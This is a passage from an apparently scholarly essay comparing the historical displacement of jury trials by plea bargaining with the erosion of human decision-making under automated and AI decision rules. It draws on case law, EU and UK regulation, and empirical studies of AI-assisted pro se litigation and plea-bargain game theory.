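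Kennedy used the remark as a reason to extend protection, though readers often quote it as a lament. The state had argued that a fair trial cured any earlier mistake by the lawyer. Kennedy answered that the trial itself was Cooper's injury. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* describes a companion case decided the same day, *Missouri v. Frye*, in which a lawyer had let plea offers lapse without telling the client. Justice Antonin Scalia objected in dissent that the Court had turned plea bargaining from a "necessary evil" into a constitutional entitlement. Scalia had a point about the direction of the law, since the Constitution now protected a defendant's chance to avoid the trial it had guaranteed. But refusing Cooper's claim would have left defendants without competent advice at the stage where most of their cases end, and it wouldn't have brought trials back.

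More recently, the U.S. Supreme Court limited what a defendant can waive. Federal plea agreements often include a promise not to appeal the sentence, which the defendant makes before he knows what it will be. The defendant in *Hunter v. United States* (2026) made that promise and admitted stealing $38,649. The judge sentenced him to 51 months based on a total of $488,352, which included conduct from charges that prosecutors had dropped, and ordered him to take any mental health medication his doctor prescribed. Eight justices held that a court can't enforce the promise if doing so would cause a miscarriage of justice, and that Hunter should have the chance to challenge the medication order on that ground.

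Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing separately, partly blamed the Court for the "conveyor belt of plea bargains" that had replaced jury trials. Reason reports that he wondered whether prosecutors might one day demand that a defendant also give up juries in any future case. Only two justices joined his opinion, neither a fellow conservative, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Expands Exceptions to Plea-Deal Appeal Waivers* (2026). Under the decision, defendants can still waive trial itself.

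A ruling that strengthens the right to a jury may still produce few juries. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud are entitled to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil fines, which the agency had been imposing through in-house judges. Mazzone (2026) expects the agency to offer lower penalties to defendants who agree in advance to its in-house process. If many accept, the number of juries will stay about the same.

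### Who can give up a human decision today

The same distinction applies to rules that promise a human decision where software could make one. Some give the affected person a right, which she might waive, while others impose a duty on the institution that her consent can't remove. The table compares four such rules with the American jury.

| Rule | Can the person waive the human? | Can the state remove the human? | What counts as human involvement |
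|---|---|---|---|
| US federal criminal jury since *Patton* | Yes, if the prosecutor and judge agree | No, if a defendant facing a serious charge insists | A unanimous jury verdict in a trial that a judge supervises |
| GDPR Article 22 (EU) | For the first decision, but not for later review | Yes, through a law with suitable safeguards | A person with real authority to change the result |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | In effect, by never asking for review | Usually, if review is available on request | "Meaningful" involvement, which ministers can define further |
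| AI Act (EU) | No | No article expressly forbids it, but the preamble opposes it | A competent overseer who can reject or stop the system's output |
| Kerala High Court policy (India) | No | Only by changing the policy | A judge who makes the findings and the decision |

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22 allows such a decision when it is necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorizes it, or when the person explicitly consents. A bank could therefore ask a loan applicant to accept a decision by software. She would give up less than an American defendant who pleads guilty, because after a decision based on a contract or consent, she can still ask for a person to intervene,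 give her side and contest the result.

European law also makes it harder to obtain consent by pressure. The GDPR's preamble treats consent as invalid if the person can't refuse without suffering for it, and it casts doubt on consent given to a public authority. Most plea bargains would fail that standard, since a defendant who refuses risks a longer sentence. A European benefits agency would find it difficult to copy the American method by offering faster payment to claimants who give up a human decision.

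However, the agency may not need anyone's consent, because a legislature can authorize automated decisions directly if the law contains suitable safeguards. Article 22 lists human intervention as a minimum safeguard only for decisions based on a contract or consent. For decisions authorized by law, the expectation of human intervention appears in the preamble, which guides interpretation but doesn't bind in the same way. A separate directive for police and prosecutors has no exception for consent, and it requires any law that authorizes an automated decision to preserve at least a right to human intervention.

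In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice took a strict view of what counts as human involvement. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely a person is to repay a debt. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had produced her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise companies could escape Article 22 by having software at one firm produce the answer and an employee at another act on it.

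The Court also read Article 22, which is worded as a personal right, as a general prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it. In *Patton*, the American justices did the opposite when they read a provision worded as a command ("shall be by jury") as a personal right. The European prohibition still has exceptions, though, so it is much weaker than the rule in *Cancemi*.

Article 22 may soon change. The European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025, in a package that *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as a way to cut businesses' compliance costs. Under the proposed text, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. That would remove one of the main arguments against automating routine approvals. The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on October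 21, 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the other EU institutions were still to come, so the changes were not yet law at that point (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general prohibition, and an organization may now make significant decisions by software alone if it tells people about the decisions and lets them comment, obtain human intervention, and contest the result. Stricter conditions, including explicit consent in some cases, still apply to sensitive information such as health records. Under the Act, a decision is automated when there is no "meaningful human involvement", and a minister may specify by regulation which kinds of involvement qualify.

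Under the British rule, a person doesn't have to waive anything, because no human considers her case unless she asks after receiving a decision. American federal courts already treat civil juries this way, since a party who doesn't demand one in time loses the right. If most people accept the first decision, human review could become as rare as the civil jury without anyone signing a waiver. How many people will ask, and whether the review will be more than a formality, are empirical questions.

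The EU's AI Act is closer to the older American idea of limiting the institution. It classifies AI systems that help judges research facts and law, or apply the law to facts, as high-risk. Makers must design such a system so that a person can understand its output, avoid relying on it too readily, and override or stop it. Courts that use one must assign its oversight to someone with the necessary training and authority. A litigant can't release the court from these duties, because they aren't rights that she holds.

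Two gaps weaken the Act as a guarantee. The statement that final decision-making must remain "a human-driven activity" is in the preamble, and no article expressly bans a judgment by software. The Act also exempts tools that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, and it may be hard to distinguish preparing a decision from making one. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind.

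A 2025 policy of the High Court of Kerala, in India, prohibits judges and staff in the state's district courts from using AI to arrive at any finding, order or judgment. Approved tools may assist with other work under human supervision, and the judge remains responsible for the decision. The parties cannot waive the prohibition. But the policy is an internal rule, and the High Court can rewrite it more easily than a constitution can be amended. The policy also depends on judges to report honestly how they reached a result.

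None of these rules fully parallels the jury's legal history. Most criminal cases lost their juries because defendants waived them, but the Kerala policy and the AI Act do not let litigants waive human judgment. These two rules are more vulnerable to hollowing out, because a judge can remain in place and sign what the software produced. The GDPR and the British Act leave more room for bypass, in which no official sees the case.

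### Whether people should have such a right

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examines several possible grounds for a general right to a human decision, including accuracy and a person's interest in taking part in the decision and hearing the reasons for it. He finds that none of them justifies such a right. Human officials also make errors, act on bias and give poor explanations, and a well-designed system may do better on each count. Many complaints about automated decisions are about bad systems rather than automation itself. Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, with legal standards for its accuracy, fairness and treatment of private information.

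If Huq is right, it might not matter much that a right to a human has become nominal, provided that something better has replaced the human. His argument is persuasive for a tax refund or a parking fine, where there's usually a correct answer and the person mostly wants it quickly. It's also a useful warning about the rules in the table, most of which are satisfied if a human took part, whether or not the decision improved.

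Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson had already argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy the people who judge others should themselves be liable to judgment under the same rules. A juror who convicts a neighbor of theft could one day be the defendant, but software can't be, so this reason for human judgment doesn't depend on how accurate the software is. The argument seems strongest for criminal punishment, and it fits juries better than salaried officials, who may never expect to apply for the benefits they deny to others.

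Huq can reply that most people would give up this symmetry for a lower risk of wrongful conviction, and many probably would. But if human judgment also has value for the public, a defendant's willingness to give it up doesn't settle whether he should be allowed to. The New York judges in *Cancemi* took that position in 1858, and the Supreme Court rejected it in *Patton*.

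## Caseload pressure as a cause of displacement

Courts had made it lawful for defendants to give up a jury, and the usual explanation for why so many did is the number of cases. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote in 1971 that without plea bargains the country would need many times as many judges and courtrooms (quoted in Langbein, *Understanding the Short History of Plea Bargaining*, 1979). Lawyers who worry about AI often reason similarly. They expect software to make suing so cheap that cases fill the courts and judges have to hand part of their work to software. The history of the jury suggests a somewhat different cause, the cost of each contested case, which leads to different predictions about AI.

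### How trials became expensive

Jury trials at the Old Bailey were still quick in the 1730s, when two panels of twelve jurors could try up to a hundred cases in a few days. A jury usually heard several unrelated cases before considering any of them, and it often gave its verdicts without leaving the courtroom. The victim typically presented the case himself. The defendant had no lawyer to speak for him, so he responded to each witness during the trial. The judge questioned everyone, told the jurors what he thought of the evidence, and could send them back to reconsider a verdict he disliked.

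According to Langbein, no ordinary English criminal trial lasted more than a day until 1794. By 1968 the average felony jury trial in Los Angeles reportedly took 7.2 days, about twice as long as in 1964. Langbein blames the longer trials on the lawyers and evidence rules that courts had added since the eighteenth century.

When trials were quick, courts had little reason to encourage guilty pleas. Langbein was trying to explain the historical research of Albert Alschuler, who found no significant evidence of plea bargaining before the nineteenth century. Alschuler points out in *Plea Bargaining and Its History* that a long record of courts managing without plea bargaining would make it harder to call the practice an economic necessity.

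Langbein reports one exception, from the work of the historian J. S. Cockburn. In the courts around London, guilty pleas were almost unknown for the first thirty years of Elizabeth I's reign. Felony cases then increased rather suddenly, and between 1587 and 1590 guilty pleas became routine, sometimes entered by half the prisoners at a session. The surviving indictments contain what look like bargains. For example, officials revalued stolen goods at under twelve pence, which reduced the charge from grand to petty larceny. This is good evidence that a surge in cases can displace trials even when they are quick, as they still were then. It is also evidence that trials can recover, because by about 1670 nearly every felony was going to a jury again. Langbein didn't know what had relieved the pressure.

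Rising costs also don't explain why American courts turned to plea bargains in particular. Germany and France had growing caseloads and professional police too, but when Langbein wrote, they had not adopted the practice. He suggests that features of English and American law made it easy. English victims traditionally ran their own prosecutions and had some freedom to drop them, much as a plaintiff can settle a lawsuit, and American district attorneys inherited that freedom. A guilty plea also ended the case, whereas a German defendant who confessed still went to trial, though a shorter one.

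Many nineteenth-century American judges were elected and didn't want sole responsibility for sending people to prison or the gallows. This made them reluctant to replace jury trials with trials by a judge alone, though that might seem the more obvious way to save money. A plea bargain spared them from reaching a verdict at all. High costs created demand for a cheaper alternative to jury trials, and existing legal rules and judges' interests influenced which one courts adopted. Rules and interests are likely to influence whether agencies adopt AI too, since an overloaded agency could instead simplify its human hearings.

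### Busy courts and quiet courts

If crowded courts were the main cause of plea bargaining, courts with few cases should have tried a much larger share of them. Heumann (1975), in *A Note on Plea Bargaining and Case Pressure*, tested this with records from Connecticut's nine Superior Courts, which handled the state's more serious crimes. From 1880 to 1954, these courts tried an average of 8.7% of their cases. The three quietest courts closed between 34 and 73 cases a year on average, and the three busiest between 261 and 332. The two groups' trial rates differed little, especially after 1910, and in many years the quiet courts tried a smaller share than the busy ones.

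Heumann acknowledges a weakness in this comparison. He didn't know how many judges and prosecutors each court had, so a court with few cases may have been under as much pressure as one with many. A 1971 change in Connecticut law gave him a better test. It let the lower courts handle crimes punishable by up to five years in prison, instead of one. The Superior Courts lost 42% of their criminal cases but kept the same 35 judges and 31 prosecutors.

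| Superior Court | Cases, 1970–71 | Trials | Trial rate | Cases, 1972–73 | Trials | Trial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartford | 1,822 | 55 | 3.0% | 927 | 30 | 3.2% |
| New Haven | 955 | 43 | 4.5% | 482 | 23 | 4.8% |
| Fairfield | 889 | 42 | 4.7% | 441 | 21 | 4.8% |
| All nine courts | 5,213 | 231 | 4.4% | 3,004 | 114 | 3.8% |

The same staff, with far fewer cases, held half as many trials. This is surprising because the cases that remained were the more serious ones, which usually go to trial more often. Heumann warns that judges may have spent the spare time on civil suits, and that the offenses moved to the lower courts might have produced most of the trials, though he sees no reason to expect this. Two years may also have been too short for lawyers to change habits they had formed under pressure.

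Heumann's explanation comes from interviews with 71 judges, prosecutors and defense lawyers. Nearly all thought that 80 to 90% of defendants had committed the crime, that many of these had no real defense, and that a guilty plea brought a lighter sentence. A defendant in that position wants a deal even when the courts aren't busy. Lawyers who had practiced since the 1930s dismissed the idea that plea bargaining was new. Heumann still thought that a heavy caseload could affect the terms, for instance by leading prosecutors to drop weak cases, offer more lenient deals or seek harsher sentences after a trial.

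Heumann's evidence comes from only one state, but other researchers have also doubted the caseload explanation. *Plea Bargaining Reexamined* (1979), a review of his later book, mentions several other studies that explain plea bargaining without caseload pressure. *No Job Too Small*, a study of lower criminal courts, disputes the common view that heavy caseloads and the cost of litigation make high rates of guilty pleas inevitable there. The fall in the number of federal trials, and not just in their share, also casts doubt on the caseload explanation.

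Heumann's results are compatible with Langbein's. Even in a Connecticut court with a light caseload, a trial needed lawyers, could take days, and exposed the defendant to a heavier sentence. Premise 2 therefore still holds as a claim about how burdensome a contested case is compared with the alternative, but it is much weaker as a claim about crowded courts.

If the same is true of AI, a light caseload won't protect human decision-makers. An agency with few claims would still save money by letting software decide them, and a claimant might still prefer an answer today to a hearing in three months. Hiring more officials would do little to bring human decisions back. The prediction that displacement will come fastest where caseloads are heavy would also need revising, because the difference in cost between a human and an automated decision may matter more.

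### Legal thermostats

In civil courts, a rise in cases can also displace human decisions through changes in the rules. Arbel calls these rules "legal thermostats" because judges and legislators tighten them when there are more cases than the courts can handle, until the number of lawsuits falls.

In Arbel's account, the process starts when suing becomes easier and less expensive. Lawyers' fees are one obstacle today, and another is that many people never realize they have suffered a legal wrong. Arbel asked ChatGPT about a landlord who wanted a tenant to pay for removing mold from a basement. ChatGPT answered that this was usually the landlord's responsibility, which could alert a tenant to a possible legal claim. The same software can then draft the complaint and the replies to the landlord's lawyers.

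As more people sue and their filings get longer, judges with limited time look for ways to reduce the load. They can demand more detail in a complaint or stronger proof of a claim, and court administrators or legislators can raise fees. The right to sue remains in law but becomes nominal as fewer people can use it successfully. Unlike defendants who accept a plea bargain, these plaintiffs never choose to give up their right.

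One of Arbel's examples is the Prison Litigation Reform Act, which Congress passed in response to a sharp rise in prisoners' lawsuits in the early 1990s. The Act requires prisoners to use up the prison's own complaint procedures before they sue. Senator Orrin Hatch, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, said it would relieve a system "overburdened by frivolous prisoner lawsuits". A guard who beats a prisoner still violates the prisoner's rights, but the prisoner can now lose the case by filing an internal complaint late or in the wrong place.

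Examples like this show that lawmakers have tightened rules after a surge, but not that they usually do, because Arbel doesn't compare them with surges after which the rules stayed the same. Some of his other examples are more about the cost of each case than the number of cases. In 2007 and 2009, the Supreme Court began to require that a complaint contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, largely because it worried about how much discovery costs defendants. Research that Arbel cites found that the change had little effect on filings except among people without lawyers, whose cases courts dismissed more often.

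AI could weaken this filter. Writing a detailed complaint used to take skill and effort, which discouraged some people with weak claims. A language model can now write one in minutes, and may invent facts that make the claim look stronger. Arbel therefore expects that courts will have to tighten such rules repeatedly.

How far litigation might rise is largely guesswork. Arbel calls a doubling "not implausible" because so many legal problems never reach a court. He mentions a twofold or fivefold increase only as a hypothetical, when discussing how much money the courts would need. He expects that most potential claims will never become lawsuits. He says readers should consider his central claim disproven if AI has had no noticeable and practically important effect on litigation within five to eight years.

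### The rise in lawsuits without lawyers

Early federal figures suggest that a surge in cases involving people without lawyers has begun. Shah and Levy examined more than 4.5 million civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005, excluding prisoners' suits and mass litigation. Cases involving people without lawyers averaged about 23,200 a year until 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025, which raised their share to 16.8%. Almost all of the growth came from plaintiffs without lawyers, while the number of cases in which only the defendant lacked one fell slightly.

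Vermont shows unusually clearly how this can happen. People without lawyers used to file about 45 cases a year in its federal court, but they filed 1,121 in 2024. Nearly all the new cases asked a judge to order the immigration service to decide a delayed application. Applicants had been sharing instructions online, and one widely read guide recommended drafting the papers with Microsoft Copilot and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check them. Vermont is too small to account for the national rise, however, and in all but six states the 2025 total was higher than in any year before 2023.

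Shah and Levy ran 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text. Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. The sample probably overrepresents complaints by lawyers, because it comes from a public archive to which lawyers, journalists and researchers contribute most of the documents.

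In *The New Pro Se* ("pro se" means appearing without a lawyer), Cohen-Sasson (2026) separately studied the same surge using about 2.8 million cases. The share of cases brought by plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 16.94% afterward. Shah and Levy's numbers are almost the same, but their 16.8% is for 2025 alone, while Cohen-Sasson's figures are averages for the whole periods before and after the release. By the last quarter of fiscal year 2025, the share in Cohen-Sasson's data had reached 22.3%. Both studies rely on the same government database, so their agreement on the size of the surge isn't independent confirmation.

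Cohen-Sasson's most useful addition is a test of the trend. The share rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year before ChatGPT's release and by about three points a year afterward. The increase accelerated gradually rather than jumping at the release, as one would expect with a technology that people take time to discover.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) objects that Shah and Levy can't show that AI caused the increase. It says the increase began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and suggests growing household debt as another cause. It also notes that federal agencies have cut back on suing on behalf of consumers and victims of discrimination, which may have left people to sue for themselves in 2025.

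Shah and Levy concede the main point. Everyone gained access to the same AI tools at about the same time, so they have no comparison group, and they say that they don't identify a causal effect (although their conclusion calls the increase "technology-driven" anyway). But the rival explanations fit the data less well than AI does:

- **An earlier start.** Much of the rise after 2021 was a recovery from the pandemic. On another measure in Shah and Levy's data, the share without lawyers fell from 14.1% in 2019 to 12.5% in 2021, returned to 14.1% in 2022, and only then climbed to 19.9% in 2025.
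- **Household debt.** People who fall behind on their debts usually get sued, so they should appear as defendants, but the growth was among plaintiffs. Cohen-Sasson also found that the share of people without lawyers who asked the court to waive its fee fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.
- **Weaker federal enforcement.** This may have added to the total in 2025. But the share had already risen from 11.4% to 14.5% in the year to September 2024, before the change of administration.

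Georgetown Law also distrusts AI detectors, partly because they tend to flag the writing of people who aren't native English speakers. The detector's single flag among the 800 older complaints is good evidence against that concern, since those were real legal documents. A more serious problem is that detecting AI use in a complaint doesn't show that the plaintiff would have stayed out of court without it. Cohen-Sasson has some indirect evidence of this. Among recent complaints that didn't use a standard court form, 79% of those with signs of AI writing came from plaintiffs who hadn't appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the others.

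AI is probably the main cause of the surge, but nobody has measured how much of it AI caused. The overall increase is still modest. Civil filings in 2025, counting cases with and without lawyers, were about 14% above their average before AI, far less than the doubling that Arbel considers possible.

### Whether cases take longer

Cases involving people without lawyers take about as long as they did before the pandemic. Shah and Levy found that the share of each month's new cases that closed within 180 days has stayed within its pre-pandemic range, and periods of 90 and 365 days give much the same result. They used fixed periods because the slowest recent cases are still open, so an average of the closed ones would make the courts look faster than they are. *The New Pro Se* can't confirm their finding because Cohen-Sasson recorded the stage at which each case ended, not how long it took.

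Courts are handling many more docket entries in the same time, though. By the second quarter of 2025, cases without lawyers were generating 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Part of the increase came from more cases, but entries per case also rose, from 16.9 to 23.3. In cases with lawyers, they rose less, from 18.2 to 22.5; that rise may have occurred because lawyers use AI too.

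The results of cases without lawyers have changed only a little. Among those that closed within 180 days, judges dismissed 63%, up from 60%, and settlements rose from 20% to 23%. Clear wins stayed below 1%. Georgetown Law suggests that the small rise in settlements and a fall in outright losses may mean these litigants are doing better. In civil rights cases and a mixed group of other federal statutory suits, however, Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI writing cited more law but were dismissed more often, at 61% compared with 54% for the others. They were also more likely to end before the defendant answered. AI may be helping people write polished versions of weak claims, although many recent cases are still open, so the final results could differ.

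Cases take no longer, possibly because the courts had spare capacity or because judges and their staff now spend less time on each document. Research by Bert Huang, which Arbel cites, found that a rise in administrative cases could lead judges to scrutinize other civil appeals less closely. If that is happening again, a heavy caseload is reducing the human judgment in each case before any software decides anything, and figures on case length would not show it.

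Some judges are already restricting access to the courts. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare for US federal courts* describes a plaintiff named Sauve who used ChatGPT and Claude to write a new complaint, along with 50 additional filings. Court staff had to read and catalog all of them before Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case in a 14-page ruling. Schiltz then ordered the court to shred anything else Sauve sent. The order limits the court's workload by restricting one person's access, and it's easy to sympathize with the judge. But it would also block a valid claim if Sauve ever had one.

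### Using AI to relieve the courts

Arbel wants courts to adopt AI partly because he doubts the alternatives would work. Bans would hurt the people who most need help, and disclosure rules for AI would soon be as uninformative as disclosure rules for search engines. Money alone won't solve the problem either. Even if Congress could move all of the roughly $2.7 billion spent on civil legal aid to the federal courts, their $9.4 billion budget would grow by less than a third.

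Arbel proposes software that would assist judges rather than replace them. It would summarize each document as it arrived, and a judge could ask it whether a brief mentions a particular meeting or deadline, or use it to explore what a disputed phrase in a contract ordinarily means. He compares the tool to a diligent lawyer of middling ability who is always on call, and he expects judges to check any answer that matters. Shah and Levy mention a more drastic possibility, a new lower court that would sort the simplest cases mostly with AI.

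Arbel's plan could protect people's right to sue while weakening the judge's role in deciding their cases. He warns judges not to ask the software which claims in a document are credible, because the software would then be doing the judging. But a judge who adopts the tool because she has no time to read every filing may not have time to check its answers either, and asking it which claims are credible would save her the most work.

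The plan also doesn't address the cause Langbein identified. If juries lost their work because trials became too expensive, the most direct remedy would be to use AI to make trials cheaper. Arbel's tools mainly help judges get through documents faster. They would reduce the cost of ruling on paper, which was already cheaper than a trial, and leave trials about as expensive as before.

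## Choices that are rational for each person and costly for all

Defendants give up trials even in quiet courts, because most of them expect to do better with a plea. Premise 3 relies on choices of this kind, which can benefit each defendant and still leave defendants worse off as a group. In *The Prisoners’ (Plea Bargain) Dilemma*, the law professors Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2010) explain that each defendant may be right to accept his offer even though defendants together would serve far less time if they all refused.

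### How room for ten trials can produce a hundred pleas

Prosecutors have many more cases than they can take to trial, so they couldn't carry out a threat to try every defendant. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar ask why nearly all defendants plead guilty anyway.

In a hypothetical case, a prosecutor has charged 100 people and can take only ten to trial. Conviction at trial means ten years in prison, and juries convict in four cases out of five, so defendants who go to trial serve eight years on average. She offers each defendant five years for a guilty plea.

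If all 100 defendants refuse the five-year offer, the prosecutor tries ten of them and drops the other 90 cases. The group can expect a total of 80 years in prison, or 0.8 years each. A defendant with a one-in-ten chance of facing trial has no reason to accept five years, and the prosecutor would have to offer less than 0.8 years to persuade him.

She does much better by approaching ten defendants at a time. She tells the first ten that their cases have priority and that she will use all her trials on them if they refuse. Each now faces a certain trial, which would cost him eight years on average, so he takes the five. Because they all pleaded guilty, she still has room for ten trials and can make the same threat to the next ten. After ten rounds all 100 have pleaded guilty, for a total of 500 years, and the court hasn't held a single trial. (She could have asked for almost eight years each.)

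The method works only if defendants know roughly where they stand in the order. They can often infer this from the charge, since a man accused of murder can assume that his case matters more to the prosecutor than a theft. If the order is unclear, some defendants will gamble that they are near the bottom. According to Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, a prosecutor with fewer resources therefore needs clearer priorities.

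The title of their article refers to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in which each of two suspects does better by confessing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stayed silent. The defendants face a slightly different problem, called a coordination problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Suppose the prosecutor makes all 100 offers at once and picks at random whom to try among those who refuse. A defendant who expects everyone else to accept should accept too, because he would certainly be tried if he refused alone. If he expects everyone else to refuse, he should refuse. The two choices are equally good when 16 defendants refuse, because ten trials spread over 16 people give each an average sentence of five years. With 17 or more refusals, refusing is better.

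A known order of priority removes that chance to coordinate. The ten defendants at the top will face trial no matter how many others hold out, so a plea is better for them. Compared with mass refusal, the sequence of offers gives those ten people three fewer years each and the other 90 five more years each.

The model also helps explain why Connecticut's courts did not try a larger share of cases after their criminal caseload fell. If the prosecutor in the example could try 20 cases instead of ten, all 100 defendants would still plead guilty.

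But the 80-year total is unrealistic, as Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar point out. Without plea bargains, a legislature wouldn't let 90 of every 100 suspects go. It would probably give prosecutors more money or make trials cheaper. They therefore claim only that a defendant's voluntary acceptance of a plea bargain doesn't prove that plea bargaining helps him, not that defendants as a group would gain if it ended.

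Premise 3 holds in this model, since every defendant chooses rationally given the offer he faces. But the model makes it harder to describe the jury's role as fading by itself, because the prosecutor decides who receives an offer, when, and on what terms. If the offers had been timed differently, the same defendants would rationally have refused them.

### What a plea is worth to a defendant

Robert Scott and William Stuntz made the classic case for plea bargains in 1992. *Plea Bargaining as Contract* treats the deal as an exchange of risks. Without a deal, the defendant risks the maximum sentence and the prosecutor risks an expensive trial that ends in an acquittal. To avoid those risks, the defendant gives up his chance of acquittal and the prosecutor gives up her chance of a heavier sentence. If each cares more about avoiding the risk than about the chance given up, both gain, and forbidding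 the deal would make the right to trial less valuable to the defendant.

This is convincing for a defendant whom the prosecutor would take to trial. The disagreement with Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar is over how many such defendants there are. A New York defense lawyer responded to their article on his blog, Simple Justice, that no prosecutor had ever backed down when he pushed a case to the limit. He wrote that individual prosecutors want trial experience and don't much care whether the office as a whole has the resources for the trials. A public defender replied that prosecutors had backed down several times in his cases, mostly in minor assault cases.

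Both reports fit the model. A prosecutor's threat should be credible in serious cases and weaker in minor ones, and the lawyer who never saw a prosecutor back down said he handled serious cases. He also observed that the people who would escape charges without pleas are mainly those who now get trivial sentences. If he is right, the example exaggerates the harm, because every defendant in it gets the same five-year offer. Refusing together might save the 90 defendants with the least serious cases only a few months each.

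The trial penalty is the gap between the sentence offered for a plea and the sentence expected after conviction at trial. Scott and Stuntz cite state figures for serious felonies in 1986, when defendants convicted at trial received 145 months on average and those who pleaded guilty received 72. The medians were much closer, at 90 and 60 months, so a few very long sentences explain much of the difference in averages. Neither comparison measures the penalty well, because people who go to trial may have committed worse crimes than people who plead.

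The chance of acquittal lowers the expected sentence from a trial. In 1989 juries and judges acquitted 23% of federal defendants who went to trial, and the rate in state felony cases was slightly lower. Applying 23% to the state averages gives an expected trial sentence of about 112 months, still far above the 72 months for a plea. With the medians, the result is about 69 months against 60 for a plea, close enough that some defendants could reasonably choose trial. David Abrams's *Is Pleading Really a Bargain?* (2011) found that defendants in Cook County, Illinois, would on average have received shorter sentences by refusing to plead.

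The defendants may still have chosen well, despite Abrams's result. A man might accept a certain three years in prison over a one-in-four chance of ten, even though the gamble averages less, because he would lose his family if he served ten. He might also be in jail awaiting trial and want to get out. But the result does mean that premise 3 depends partly on fear of the worst outcome. People are probably less afraid of a bad decision about a parking fine or a small contract dispute, so the pressure to give up a human decision-maker should be weaker in those cases, unless the alternative is very convenient.

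### Innocent defendants and the same offers

Plea bargaining could in principle separate the guilty from the innocent. *In Defense of Plea Bargaining*, by the economist David Friedman, gives a simple model. A prosecutor has charged 100 people, 90 of them guilty, and trials reach the wrong verdict one time in ten. Conviction at trial carries 100 units of punishment, so a guilty defendant expects 90 units from a trial and an innocent one expects 10. If the prosecutor offers a plea deal of 80 units, the guilty accept and the innocent refuse. Only the ten innocent defendants go to trial, and one is convicted, the same number as if everyone had gone to trial, but none of the guilty go free.

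Friedman doesn't think real prosecutors behave this way. An acquittal looks like a failure for the prosecutor, who therefore has reason to get pleas from everyone and to make better offers where the evidence is weaker. An innocent man who expects 10 units of punishment at trial will accept an offer of 5. The prosecutor can also add charges, which raise the sentence he risks at trial. Scott and Stuntz, who defend plea bargaining, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that prosecutors can't reliably tell innocent defendants from guilty ones, so both groups receive the same deals and accept them. They want to reform plea bargaining and think abolishing it might make the problem worse.

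Lucian Dervan and Vanessa Edkins (2013) tested the innocent defendant's choice directly in *The Innocent Defendant's Dilemma*. College students took part in what they thought was a study of logic problems. Each worked alongside another student who was secretly helping the researchers, and who asked some participants for answers to a problem they were supposed to solve alone. The researcher then accused every participant of cheating. Those who admitted it would lose their payment for the study. Those who refused would go before an academic board, which they were told convicted most people. If convicted, they would lose the payment and also have to take an ethics course and be reported to their adviser.

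The deal drew confessions from 89% of the students who had cheated and 56% of those who had done nothing wrong, so it only partly separated the guilty from the innocent.

The experiment involved only 76 students, the penalty for confessing was small, and nobody faced prison or had a lawyer. A real defendant has much more to lose from a false admission, though he may also face a far bigger trial penalty. The percentages therefore don't measure how many innocent people plead guilty in court. But the experiment shows that some people who know they are innocent will confess if the alternative looks bad enough. This was already plausible, but it is hard to observe in real cases, where nobody knows for certain who is innocent.

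When an innocent defendant pleads guilty, the jury's role is reduced more than in an ordinary plea, because the jury's main job is to check whether the accusation is true. A claimant who accepts a wrong decision by software to avoid a long wait for a hearing would be in a similar position to that defendant. She may know she is entitled to the full amount and still be right to take less now.

### Whether defendants could refuse together

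If defendants have a coordination problem, their lawyers seem well placed to solve it. One public defender's office may represent thousands of defendants in the same court, and its staff know how many trials the prosecutors can manage. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar repeat a story that a New York public defender told Alschuler about prosecutors who had decided to treat forgery as worse than robbery. Forgery defendants stopped pleading guilty to felonies, and the prosecutors soon gave up the policy.

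Such victories are hard to repeat. A lawyer owes loyalty to each client separately and must tell each one about every serious offer. When a client near the top of the list gets a good offer, she can't ethically tell him to refuse it to benefit strangers. The government also pays for public defenders, and could divide their cases among private lawyers if an office organized too well. Simple Justice calls the private bar "feral at best".

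Andrew Crespo, a Harvard law professor, is more hopeful. In *No Justice, No Pleas* (2022), he argues that people facing prosecution could organize plea bargaining unions, modeled on labor unions, and threaten to plead not guilty together. Courts could not try them all, so prosecutors would have to negotiate over charges and sentences for the whole group. A strike might therefore succeed without many trials. Crespo sees this as a way to reduce mass incarceration.

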